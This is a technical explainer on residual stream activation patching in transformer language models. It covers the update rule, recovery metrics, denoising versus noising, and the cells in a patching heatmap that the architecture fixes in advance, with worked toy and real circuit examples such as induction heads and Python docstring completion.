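# Residual stream patching by layer and token position

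## The residual stream and how a patch is made

Residual stream patching is a method for finding where a language model holds a piece of information while it processes a prompt. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies the model's internal state at one layer and token from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a heatmap, with layers along one axis and tokens along the other. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks.

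Readers can easily infer too much from a bright cell in such a heatmap. How much they can conclude from it depends on how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes information along.

### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. A token's place in the prompt is its position. At each position, the model starts by looking up a vector, or list of numbers, for the token there. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

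Each layer has two parts: an attention layer, which consists of several attention heads working side by side, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. Neither part replaces the vector at a position. Each computes something and adds it on. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

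where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what attention adds and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what the MLP adds. The two additions draw on different inputs:

$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Attention at position $i$ takes in the vectors from positions 1 to $i$, so it can bring in information from an earlier word but not a later one. The MLP takes in only the vector at position $i$. As Neel Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the remaining parts of the model (the initial lookup, the normalisation steps and the final readout) also work within one position. So if information about the third word appears at the tenth, an attention head moved it there.

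Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name "residual stream" for this running vector. Writing the update rule out from the start shows what the stream contains:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \big(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\big)$$

The residual stream at a token position is the starting vector plus everything that every layer so far has added at that position. Added information stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a layer can use what another wrote ten layers earlier. The same vector can also hold different pieces of information in different directions. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

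After the last layer, the model converts each stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Every position yields a prediction, but only the one at the last position is used to continue the prompt.

An experimenter can read or overwrite the stream at three points in each layer: before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses the common names for these points, resid_pre, resid_mid and resid_post. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, part of the documentation for the widely used library TransformerLens, now recommends "hook_in" and "hook_out" for the first and last. The stream after one layer is the same vector as the stream before the next, so a row marked "layer 15" can refer to either of two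 points a whole layer apart, depending on whether the patch was made before or after the layer. Some GPT variants compute attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input, so nothing reads the stream at the middle point.

### One patch, step by step

The worked example in *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* uses Meta's 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B. The clean prompt, which yields the behaviour under study, is a question about whether Brad Pitt, Isaac Newton or Michael Jackson shares a profession with Albert Einstein. The right answer is Newton. The corrupted prompt replaces Einstein with Taylor Swift and is otherwise identical, so the right answer becomes Jackson.

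A check in the example first confirms that both names are two tokens long. The lengths must match because the procedure copies position 12 into position 12. If one name were a token longer, every later position would line up with the wrong word. When prompts differ in length, researchers need a rule for matching positions. For instance, *Temporal Preference Concepts* pairs section markers that both prompts share and interpolates between them.

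The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the residual stream after every layer at every position. This is the source run, and the saved vectors are the cache.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, without interference, and record its answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. This is the target run. When the computation reaches the chosen layer and position, overwrite the stream there with the cached vector.
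4. Let the rest of the run continue normally, and score the output.
5. Go back to step 3 with the next layer or position.

For step 4, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) formally defines a patched run as one that computes all activations in their usual order, except that a supplied vector replaces the computed one at each listed location. Patching one location therefore replaces a single vector, but it changes the result of every later computation that depends on that vector. The other positions at that layer keep their activations from the corrupted prompt, so the later layers receive a mixture of patched and corrupted activations.

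Each pass through steps 3 and 4 fills one cell of the heatmap. The Llama prompt has 28 tokens and the model has 80 layers, so the full map takes 80 × 28 = 2,240 patched runs. The map is bright at "Einstein" in the early layers, at "Newton" and the comma after it in the middle layers, and at the last position from around layer 34. Because the two prompts mention Newton identically, a bright cell at "Newton" can show only that something about the difference between Einstein and Swift has reached that position and still affects the answer. The model may be retrieving facts about Newton in those middle layers, as the example suggests, but that is a guess.

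### Scoring a patch

Most recent work scores a patch by the logit difference: the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. A single logit means little on its own, since adding 1 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference also cancels whatever raises both answers equally, such as the model's general expectation that a city name comes next. To compare cells and prompts, researchers rescale it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the usual form, here called recovery:

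$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means that the patched run's output matches the corrupted run's, and 1 means that it matches the clean run's. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies the same formula, cell by cell, to a transformer that predicts the rank of elliptic curves, so the formula does not depend on language.

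Zhang and Nanda's running example pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" (clean, answer Paris) with "The Colosseum is in" (corrupted, answer Rome). With invented logits, a single patch might come out like this:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 11 | +4 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 14 | −4 | 0 |
| Patched | 13 | 11 | +2 | 0.75 |

The patch recovers 6 of the 8 units that separate the two baselines. Paris now scores higher than the other city, though by less than in the clean run. Because the baselines are symmetrical, a recovery of 0.5 would mean that the two cities scored equally.

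The Llama example uses a simpler metric that tracks only the right answer's logit. The logit for "Isaac" was 20.06 in the clean run and 16.38 in the corrupted run, where "Michael" had the highest logit at 20.03. Each cell gives the share of that 3.69-point gap for "Isaac" that the patch closed. On the invented numbers above, this metric would give 3/5 = 0.6 instead of 0.75 because it ignores the fall in the logit for Rome. Either metric can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The Llama scores ran from −0.25 to 1.11 because some patches pushed the logit for "Isaac" below its corrupted value and others lifted it above its clean value. The choice of metric and of corrupted prompt can change the results considerably.

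### Denoising and noising

The examples so far copy clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising. It tests whether the patched state is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse, copying corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the overwritten state is necessary for the behaviour. Patching an important cell moves the recovery score towards 1 in a denoising run and towards 0 in a noising run.

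Denoising and noising the same component can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy case. Suppose that two parts of a model, A and B, both feed a third part, C, which produces the answer. If C needs both inputs, noising A alone destroys the answer, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising A restores the answer, while noising A does no harm because B still supplies the input C needs. An experimenter who ran only denoising in the first case, or only noising in the second, could wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant.

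Their other warning about denoising applies directly to the residual stream. A clean activation from layer 20 comes from a run in which all the earlier layers also processed the clean prompt, so it already contains the results of their computation. Patching it in can therefore fully restore the answer even though the layers that produced those results are still corrupted in the target run.

### Where the method and its names came from

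Overwriting an internal activation with its value from another run is now mostly called activation patching. Residual stream patching is the version that overwrites the whole stream at a position. More than one line of research brought the idea to language models.

One was causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. In a standard example due to Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators. Given "The nurse said that", the model in their example assigned 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he"; with "man" in place of "nurse", the figures became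 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much of this shift passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it takes for "man". This is a patch on a much smaller part of the model than a whole residual stream. Experimenters can also run a model on the same sentence under many different conditions, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

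Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention in the same month, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They wanted to know whether BERT, a transformer from Google, implemented a specific algorithm for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The algorithm works out how two words relate (every pug is a dog) and reverses the verdict if the sentence contains "not". They considered 36 places where BERT might store the word relation, 12 layers at each of three tokens, and swapped whole vectors between examples, much as a modern sweep does. At the most promising location they tried every pair of examples, about 7 million swaps, and found four groups in which the swaps changed the answers as the algorithm predicts. The largest group held only 98 of the 2,678 examples, but that is far more than chance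 would produce.

The sweep's familiar form comes from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where GPT models recall facts. They treated the grid of layers and positions as a causal graph. Instead of using a second prompt, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. They then restored one state at a time and scored each cell by the probability of the right answer.

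So each group named the operation after its own question (how much of an effect passes through a part, whether a network follows a given algorithm, where a fact resides). Zhang and Nanda treat all of these as names for one technique. Some writers also use the name to indicate direction, with "causal tracing" for denoising and "resample ablation" for noising. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term "causal tracing" because some people use it for the noise-based method and others for any denoising patch. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) still calls its layer-by-token sweep of the residual stream a causal trace.

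### Why researchers sweep the stream first

As a rule of thumb, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large pieces, such as the residual stream, and then moving to smaller ones. Starting large takes fewer runs. On a 12-token prompt, patching GPT-2 small's stream after each of its 12 layers at each position takes 12 × 12 = 144 runs, while patching each of its 144 attention heads separately at each position takes 1,728, not counting the MLPs. The stream at a position also holds everything the model has computed there, so the experimenter needs no prior theory about which head or MLP matters.

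*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama model calculates with weekdays, months and hours, describes its patching sweep as "coarse localization" and finds that the result appears at the last position around layer 18. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how a model compares numbers, follows its sweep by patching individual heads in layer 14. Writing one head's clean output into an otherwise corrupted stream had almost no effect, so each head patch also had to restore the stream from layer 13 at the same position.

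A residual stream patch does not show where the information came from, which *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* gives as the method's major caveat. Under the update rule, the vector at one position after 40 layers is a sum of 81 terms: the starting vector, 40 attention outputs and 40 MLP outputs. A patch replaces all of them together, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one term.

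## What the transformer's structure fixes in the heatmap

The update rule and the two prompts alone determine the values of some cells in a residual stream heatmap. These cells would have the same values in a model with random weights, so they aren't evidence of what a particular model has learned. Two examples are the bright cell at the changed word in the first row and the bright cell at the end of the prompt in the last row.

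### The grid as a causal graph

In the causal graph of Meng and colleagues, each state $h_i^{(l)}$ is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the model computes the second directly from the first. By the update rule, every arrow runs to a higher layer and to the same or a later position, so information can move only in those directions. The only arrow out of the grid runs from the last position after the last layer to the answer.

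A patch can change the answer only if the state differs between the source and target runs and a path of arrows leads from the patched node to the answer. If the state is the same in both runs, the patch overwrites a vector with an identical copy.

### Cells with values known in advance

For a 12-layer model and a ten-token prompt, the heatmap has 13 rows and 130 cells if the experimenter also patches the input before layer 1. In this example, only the sixth token differs between the clean and corrupted prompts.

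Positions 1 to 5 have a recovery of exactly 0 in every row. They hold the same tokens in both prompts, and attention cannot carry information back to them from position 6, so their states are identical in the two runs. Nanda remarks in *Attribution Patching* that, in a sweep like this, the tokens before the changed name "obviously don't matter". A clearly non-zero score there indicates a mistake, such as misaligned positions. This rule depends on each position attending only to itself and earlier positions. In BERT, where Geiger, Richardson and Potts made their swaps, every position can attend to every other, so even a word before the changed one can pick up information about it.

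In the input row, position 6 has a recovery of 1 and all the others have 0. The changed token is the only difference between the prompts, so restoring its starting vector turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one. This pattern isn't guaranteed when the prompts differ at several tokens. For example, causal tracing adds noise to the whole subject, so restoring one token of a long name may not be enough to recover the clean output.

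After the last layer, position 10 has a recovery of 1 and the other positions have 0, because no later computation uses their states. After layer 11 they can still matter, because attention in layer 12 uses them. Meng and colleagues accordingly call the strong effect they found at the last token in the last layers "unsurprising".

These rules determine 75 of the 130 cells. Of these, 65 are to the left of the changed token and ten are in the first and last rows of the remaining columns. The other 55 have to be measured. If the changed token were the last one in the prompt, the rules would determine every cell, with 1 throughout the last column and 0 everywhere else.

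The structure fixes both ends of the route, so a sweep can reveal only which positions hold the information in the middle layers and at which layers it moves. In Nanda's sweep, the information went from the changed name to the final token without stopping at any word in between, which the structure does not require.

### Patching every position at once

Everything the model does after layer $l$ depends on the states in that row and on nothing else. If $F_l$ stands for the rest of the computation, then for a prompt of $T$ tokens

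$$\text{output} = F_l\big(h_1^{(l)}, h_2^{(l)}, \dots, h_T^{(l)}\big)$$

Replacing all $T$ states with their clean values gives $F_l$ the same input as in the clean run, so it returns the clean output. Recovery is therefore 1 at every layer in every transformer, regardless of what the model has learned or where it computes its answer.

Replacing the full residual stream would recover 100% of the prediction even in a network that kept its whole answer in a single number, so full recovery is not evidence that the representation is distributed. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) replaced the full stream after one layer at a time in an 18-layer transformer that predicts values in tables. They recovered about 100% of the prediction at every layer, which they describe as consistent with "a highly distributed representation". Their evidence about depth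 has to come from their other experiments, in which they patched or removed individual attention heads.

By the same reasoning, if a set of cells blocks every path from the changed tokens to the answer, restoring all the states in that set must produce the clean answer. When only one token is changed, its input cell is such a set, and so is the cell at the last position after the last layer. In between, a single cell with a recovery of 1 suggests a similar bottleneck, though a position holding a redundant copy of the information could score just as high.

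### A worked example with two positions

A model small enough to calculate by hand shows what we can and cannot learn from the cells between the fixed ends. It has two positions, A followed by B, and the residual stream holds one number at each. A starts at 1 in the clean prompt and 0 in the corrupted prompt, while B starts at 0 in both.

- In layer 1, the MLP doubles A by adding a copy of its value to the stream.
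- In layer 2, attention adds A's value to B.
- Layer 3 does nothing.
- The output is the number at B.

The clean run outputs 2. In the corrupted run, every number is 0, including the output. Recovery is therefore the patched output divided by 2.

| Point in the run | Clean value of A | Clean value of B | Recovery from patching A | Recovery from patching B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
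| After layer 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Patching A before layer 1 puts in a 1, which layer 1 doubles and layer 2 adds to B. Patching A after layer 1 puts in the 2 directly, with the same result. Patching A after layer 2 also puts in a 2, but this has no effect on B because attention has already copied a 0 there, and no later step uses A. B's early cells have a recovery of 0 because B holds 0 at those points in both runs.

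The bright cell moves from A to B between the second row and the third, so attention in layer 2 must have moved the information. If the layer had many heads, the heatmap would not show which one moved it.

Now patch what each component adds, instead of the whole stream.

| Patched output | Clean value | Number at B at the end | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 MLP, at A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2 attention, at B | 2 | 2 | 1 |

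The MLP's clean output is only the 1 it adds. Patching it into the corrupted run leaves A's starting value at 0, so A becomes 0 + 1 = 1 and the final output is half the correct value. The attention output contains the full 2, so patching it restores the answer completely.

### Why a strong cell does not name a component

In the residual stream heatmap, A has a recovery of 1 both before and after layer 1. The MLP supplied half of the number that A holds after layer 1, but A's column doesn't show this change.

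Two variants of the model show the problem more clearly. Layer 1 is idle in both. In the first, nothing doubles the number, so the clean output is 1. In the second, the MLP in layer 3 doubles the number at B, so the clean output is 2 again. Both variants have the same eight recoveries as the original, so the heatmap doesn't show whether the doubling happens at A in layer 1, at B in layer 3, or nowhere.

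Nanda draws the same distinction for a real sweep, which tracks how information moves and "not what computation is done with that information". The prompts in that sweep differ in which of two names a sentence repeats. A model could detect the repetition at the repeated name and send that result to the last token, or it could send the name and make the comparison there. In both cases, information moves from the repeated name to the last token.

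In the toy model, the attention output got a perfect score even though attention only copied a number that the MLP had already doubled. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a component can look important in patching experiments because it aggregates or amplifies signals from earlier ones. To address this, they copy a component's weights, instead of its activations, from a model trained to follow instructions into the base version of the same model, with the input held fixed. Their experiments pointed to early-layer components as candidate sources and to middle-layer attention heads as the parts that gather and route what those sources produce.

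*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports the same limit in practice. It examines how a Llama model with 8 billion parameters selects between information in its prompt and information learned in training. Patching the residual stream appeared to switch the source after layer 16, but this revealed only the latest layer at which the intervention works. Based on other experiments, the paper attributes the selection to attention in layers 13 to 16, which the stream patches could not pick out.

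### Why a row need not add up to 1

Each row of the toy heatmap adds up to 1. This is because patching a whole row always gives a recovery of 1, and because the rest of the toy model is linear, so the effect of patching several positions together is the sum of their separate effects.

Nanda's attribution patching, a fast approximation, relies on this property. It treats the model as linear around the corrupted run and estimates every patch from the same few passes. Its estimates can be added across positions in one layer but not across layers. In the toy table, for example, A has a recovery of 1 both before and after layer 1, so adding the two would count the same information twice. Real transformers are far from linear, and Nanda finds the approximation poor for patches as large as a whole residual stream.

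A row's total can also fall below 1 or rise above it when positions interact. The two extremes are the earlier cases in which two parts feed a third that needs either both of them or only one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these AND and OR gates, and add an ADDER gate in which each input contributes separately. They built all three in a one-layer toy transformer where two attention heads feed a function of their sum, $x$. The function uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

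In the clean run, each head outputs 1 in the AND and OR versions, and the heads output 1 and 1.5 in the ADDER version. A corrupted head always outputs 0. Rescaling the model's outputs to recoveries gives the following.

| Arrangement | Function of the sum | Only head 1 clean | Only head 2 clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

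Each entry describes both a denoising patch and a noising patch. Restoring head 1 in a corrupted run and corrupting head 2 in a clean run both leave the model in the state "only head 1 clean". The two patches differ only in the baseline used for comparison, but this changes the conclusion. In the AND row, a recovery of 0 matches the corrupted run, so denoising shows no effect and noising shows the full effect. In the OR row, a recovery of 1 matches the clean run, so denoising shows the full effect and noising shows none.

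The equivalence holds exactly for a heatmap, because the later layers depend only on the states in one row. Denoising position 6 at layer 8 gives the same output as noising every other position at layer 8. If a denoising heatmap shows a recovery of 1 there, the model could lose the clean states at all the other positions in that layer and still answer correctly. This does not mean that the model would fail without the clean state at position 6, since another position might hold the same information.

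When the model needs information from both of two positions (an AND arrangement), a whole row of a denoising heatmap can be dark even though all the information is present. In a noising heatmap, neither position appears to matter if each holds a copy of the same information.

Running both noising and denoising helps tell these cases apart. Chen and colleagues classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER if both do. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same rule. In the language models Chen and colleagues examined, OR gates typically joined backup routes for one function, while AND gates often joined routes with different functions that the task required.

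Backups do not always fit the OR gate exactly. *How to think about activation patching* separates two kinds of redundancy. In parallel redundancy, several heads or neurons represent the same thing at once, as in the OR row. In serial redundancy, a later head does nothing relevant until an earlier one is damaged, and then takes over. Noising the earlier head can then have little effect, even though it did all the relevant computation in the undisturbed run.

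### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show how a late patch can succeed when every earlier one fails. A two-layer model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. In the first layer, an attention head copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the second, an MLP neuron responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize".

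Suppose the corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones. Noising finds every part of the circuit, because corrupting either embedding, the head's output or the neuron's output breaks the completion. With denoising, only restoring the neuron's output recovers the completion. Restoring the head's output isn't enough, because it puts "Nobel" next to a random second word and the neuron needs both original words.

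The residual stream heatmap follows from the same facts. It also depends on which words the corrupted prompt changes, as this table of denoising recoveries shows.

| Patched state | Both words replaced | Only "Nobel" replaced | Only "Peace" replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position, input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First position, after layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second position, input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second position, after layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
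| Second position, after layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both words are replaced, the input row is dark, even though those two embeddings are the only source of the difference between the runs. The second position becomes bright after layer 1, once the head has copied "Nobel" there. Restoring that state supplies both halves of the combination in one vector. The first position still holds a random word, which the head in the target run copied to the second position, but the patch overwrites the result. An experimenter who saw only this column might conclude that the first position doesn't matter.

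Heimersheim and Nanda say that a successful denoising patch finds a cross-section of the circuit, a place where the necessary information has come together, rather than all the parts that brought it there. To find those parts, the experimenter can noise them or patch single connections between components. In the Nobel circuit, restoring two connections is enough for denoising, the one from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron. Under noising, those two and the connection from the head to the neuron must all stay clean.

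Real models have many more steps, and the last position collects the results of every step that feeds the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls the residual stream at the last token "a full bottleneck" for the model's computation there. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaces the last token's state for a weather request with the state for a greeting. It cautions that the state at each layer includes what earlier layers accumulated, so a large effect at a late layer need not mean that the model chose its tool there.

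### Present, used and computed

The toy circuits separate three questions about a cell: whether the information is present there, whether the model uses it from there, and whether the model computed it there. In the A-B model, A still holds a 2 after layer 2, but nothing reads it, so its recovery is 0. After layer 3, B holds a 2 that the output reads, but neither layer 3 nor any component at B did the doubling.

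Trained models can also hold information at a position without using it from there. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, where $D$ gives the digit's position. The standard formula divides $N$ by $B^D$, rounds down and takes the remainder after division by $B$. At the token for $D$, a probe (a linear model trained to read a value from the activations) recovered the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. This result alone does not show that the model calculates the quotient there and sends it on to the answer.

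To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced what the answer positions received through attention from that token with values from another prompt. When the other prompt had a different $N$ or $B$, the model gave its original answer every time. When only $D$ differed, it switched to the other prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. The quotient depends on all three numbers, so the answer positions must have been taking only $D$ from that token, not the quotient. Probes could read much of the quotient even in networks with random initial weights, which suggests that a successful probe can be weak evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. Patching the residual stream at that token between prompts that differ only in $N$ should likewise give a recovery close to 0.

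A dark cell can also mean that the information has not arrived yet. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that include an instruction not to use a particular word. The experiment replaced the stream at one position with its state from a run without the instruction. Up to layer 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, because later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. At layer 27, in cases where the model had obeyed, the same replacement raised the word's probability by 0.38. The near-zero effects in the earlier layers therefore don't show whether the model had processed the instruction.

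A dark cell may mean that the information is absent from that position, that it arrives only at a later layer, that the rest of the model doesn't use it, or that it has no effect without information from another position. A bright cell supports the more definite claim that the state at that layer and position contains information that differs between the two prompts, and that the rest of the model still uses it from there.

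## Small circuits traced token by token

Heatmaps are easiest to read when the experimenter knows in advance which words the answer depends on. The experimenter changes one of those words at a time and makes a separate heatmap for each change. In a small model, the next step is to check the interpretation by looking for the attention heads responsible for each movement of information between tokens. The two examples below, one about a surname and one about computer code, both use noising, so a bright cell marks a place where corrupted activations damage the answer. Both number layers from 0, so the 12 layers of GPT-2 small run from 0 to 11.

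### A surname in GPT-2 small

Given "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", GPT-2 small ranks "Hart" fourth among next tokens, behind some verbs but far ahead of any other name. To predict "Hart", the model has to connect the last "Alex" with the earlier one and copy the word that came after it. The answer therefore depends on the surname and both occurrences of "Alex". Three corrupted prompts each change one of these words, replacing "Hart" with "Carroll" or one "Alex" with "Sarah". The score is the logit of "Hart" minus the logit of "Carroll".

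A single patch can change the prediction greatly. Writing the residual stream from the "Carroll" prompt into the position of "Hart" after layer 6 raises "Carroll" to rank 3 and drops "Hart" to rank 1,920.

The full heatmaps show a different route for each word.

- **Surname changed.** The bright cells stay at "Hart" for most of the model. They move to the final token mostly around layer 10, with some of the shift before and after that.
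- **First "Alex" changed.** The effect starts at that word, moves to "Hart" in layer 4 and reaches the final token around layers 5 and 6. After layer 7, patching any position except the last makes no difference.
- **Last "Alex" changed.** Only the final column is bright, as it must be when the changed token is the last one.

In the middle heatmap, patching at "Hart" has an effect even though that word is the same in both prompts, so the model must have added information about the neighbouring first name to the stream there. Comparing the first two heatmaps also shows that information that depends on the first name reaches the final token several layers before the surname does. This order is consistent with a lookup in which the model first works out where to copy from and then copies.

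The two corruptions damage the answer in different ways. States from the "Carroll" prompt give "Carroll" the higher logit, while states from the "Sarah" prompt only bring the logit difference close to zero, because the model no longer has the information needed to match Alex with a surname. Both results would be 0 on the recovery scale, so the unscaled logit differences help distinguish them.

### The same task in two layers

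No one-layer model could do this lookup. In its only layer, a head at the final "Alex" would have no information that "Hart" followed the earlier "Alex". In a two-layer model, the first layer can add that information at "Hart" and the second can use it.

A two-layer model does this, and its heatmaps are much cleaner than those of GPT-2 small. In layer 0, first-name information moves to "Hart". In layer 1, both that information and the surname move from "Hart" to the final token. Patching individual heads points to head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2) for the first step and mainly to head 1.6 for the second. Researchers call this an induction circuit. One head marks each word with the word before it, and a later head uses the mark to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word.

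Both changes affect the final token in layer 1, but for different reasons. Head 1.6 copies the surname, while the first name determines whether the head finds the right position to copy from. If the first name is "Sarah", the head finds no match and doesn't copy "Hart". The final token's stream then differs between the two runs even if neither "Alex" nor "Sarah" was copied there from the start of the prompt. So when a bright cell moves from one column to another, the new position now depends on the changed word, but the word itself may not have been copied there.

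It is less clear why GPT-2 small spreads the same steps over several layers. One guess is that a model learns several slightly different versions of the same procedure when it is much larger than the task requires. Another is that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, encourages backups.

### Argument names in a docstring

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, traced a longer route. A docstring is a description written inside a function, and one common style gives each argument a line beginning with ":param". If the function's definition lists the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has already covered "load" and "size", the next ":param" should be followed by "files".

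Their model has four attention layers and no MLPs, and it completes prompts like this correctly about 75% of the time. It could be counting, since the third line describes the third argument. To rule this out, they added more argument names to the definition, so that the model had to find "size" there and take the name after it. Its accuracy fell to 56%, still above the 17% expected by chance.

The experiment used 50 prompts with random words as argument names and corrupted the prompts in three ways. The first replaced the answer in the definition ("files"), the second replaced the names before it ("load" and "size"), and the third replaced the names in the docstring. The score was the logit of the right name minus the highest logit of any wrong name. The table shows where a patch lowered this score the most.

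| Point in the run | "files" changed in the definition | "load" and "size" changed in the definition | "load" and "size" changed in the docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | "files" | "size" | "size" in the docstring |
| Between layers 0 and 1 | "files" | "size" | "size" in the docstring |
| Between layers 1 and 2 | "files" | the comma after "size", and partly "size" | the last "param" |
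| Between layers 2 and 3 | "files" | "files" | the last "param" |
| After layer 3 | the last "param" | the last "param" | the last "param" |

Information about the answer word stays at that word's position until layer 3 copies it to the end of the prompt. When Heimersheim and Janiak patched the heads one at a time, heads 3.0 and 3.6 stood out. From the last "param", both attend to all the argument names, but about twice as strongly to the right one.

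Information about the preceding name, "size", takes a less direct route. In layer 1, head 1.4 copies it to the comma after "size", and in layer 2, head 2.0 copies it from the comma to "files". Like "Hart" in the earlier example, "files" then carries information about the name before it. The cell at "files" between layers 2 and 3 is therefore bright in two of the heatmaps, in one because it holds the answer and in the other because it holds the information that identifies "files" as the answer.

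In the docstring, head 1.4 instead works as an induction head and brings information about "size" to the last "param". By layer 3, the last "param" holds information about which name came just before, and "files" holds information about which name it follows. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 can match the two and copy "files".

### What the docstring heatmaps leave out

Patching "size" in the docstring has no effect after layer 1, and patching it in the definition has none after layer 2. Heimersheim and Janiak stress that the position of "size" will almost always still contain information about that word in later layers, even though the model's performance no longer depends on it. The end of a bright column therefore means only that the model has stopped using the information from that position, and a probe might still read it there many layers later.

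Some heads in the circuit don't show up in these heatmaps. Head 0.2 seems to mark each name in the docstring as following a ":param", which head 1.4 needs to find the name. But ":param" is the same in every prompt, so head 0.2's output barely changes between prompts and patching it does nothing. The pair had to run another experiment to find this head, replacing one of the "param" tokens, and they are less sure about it than about the others.

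Head 0.5 goes unnoticed in the stream heatmap for another reason. Patching its output changes the logit difference by up to 1.1, while the model's average logit difference on this task is 0.5. But the head mostly transforms each token and writes the result back to the same position, so the heatmap looks nearly the same before and after layer 0.

To test the whole circuit, Heimersheim and Janiak kept eight heads intact (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6) and patched corrupted outputs into all the others. The model then chose the right name 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for chance. Keeping head 1.0 intact as well raised accuracy to 48%, and adding heads 0.1 and 2.3 raised it to 58%. Removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%. The heatmaps therefore led to most of the mechanism, but some heads outside the circuit improve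 accuracy and others reduce it.

### How to read bands and handovers

A vertical band is a column that stays bright over many layers, which shows that the model's output still depends on something at that position. Other changes can still happen there in the meantime, as head 0.5 demonstrates. The lower end of a band is often the most useful part, because the last important read happens there.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, used the layer where patches stop working to find specific heads in an 80-layer Llama model. They paired requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'" with requests that differed only in the length. They stopped the longer sentence where the shorter one would be about to end, patched in a state from the shorter request, and measured whether the logit of "telescope" rose. Patches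 at the token "-word" worked from around layer 4 to layer 18 and had little effect after that.

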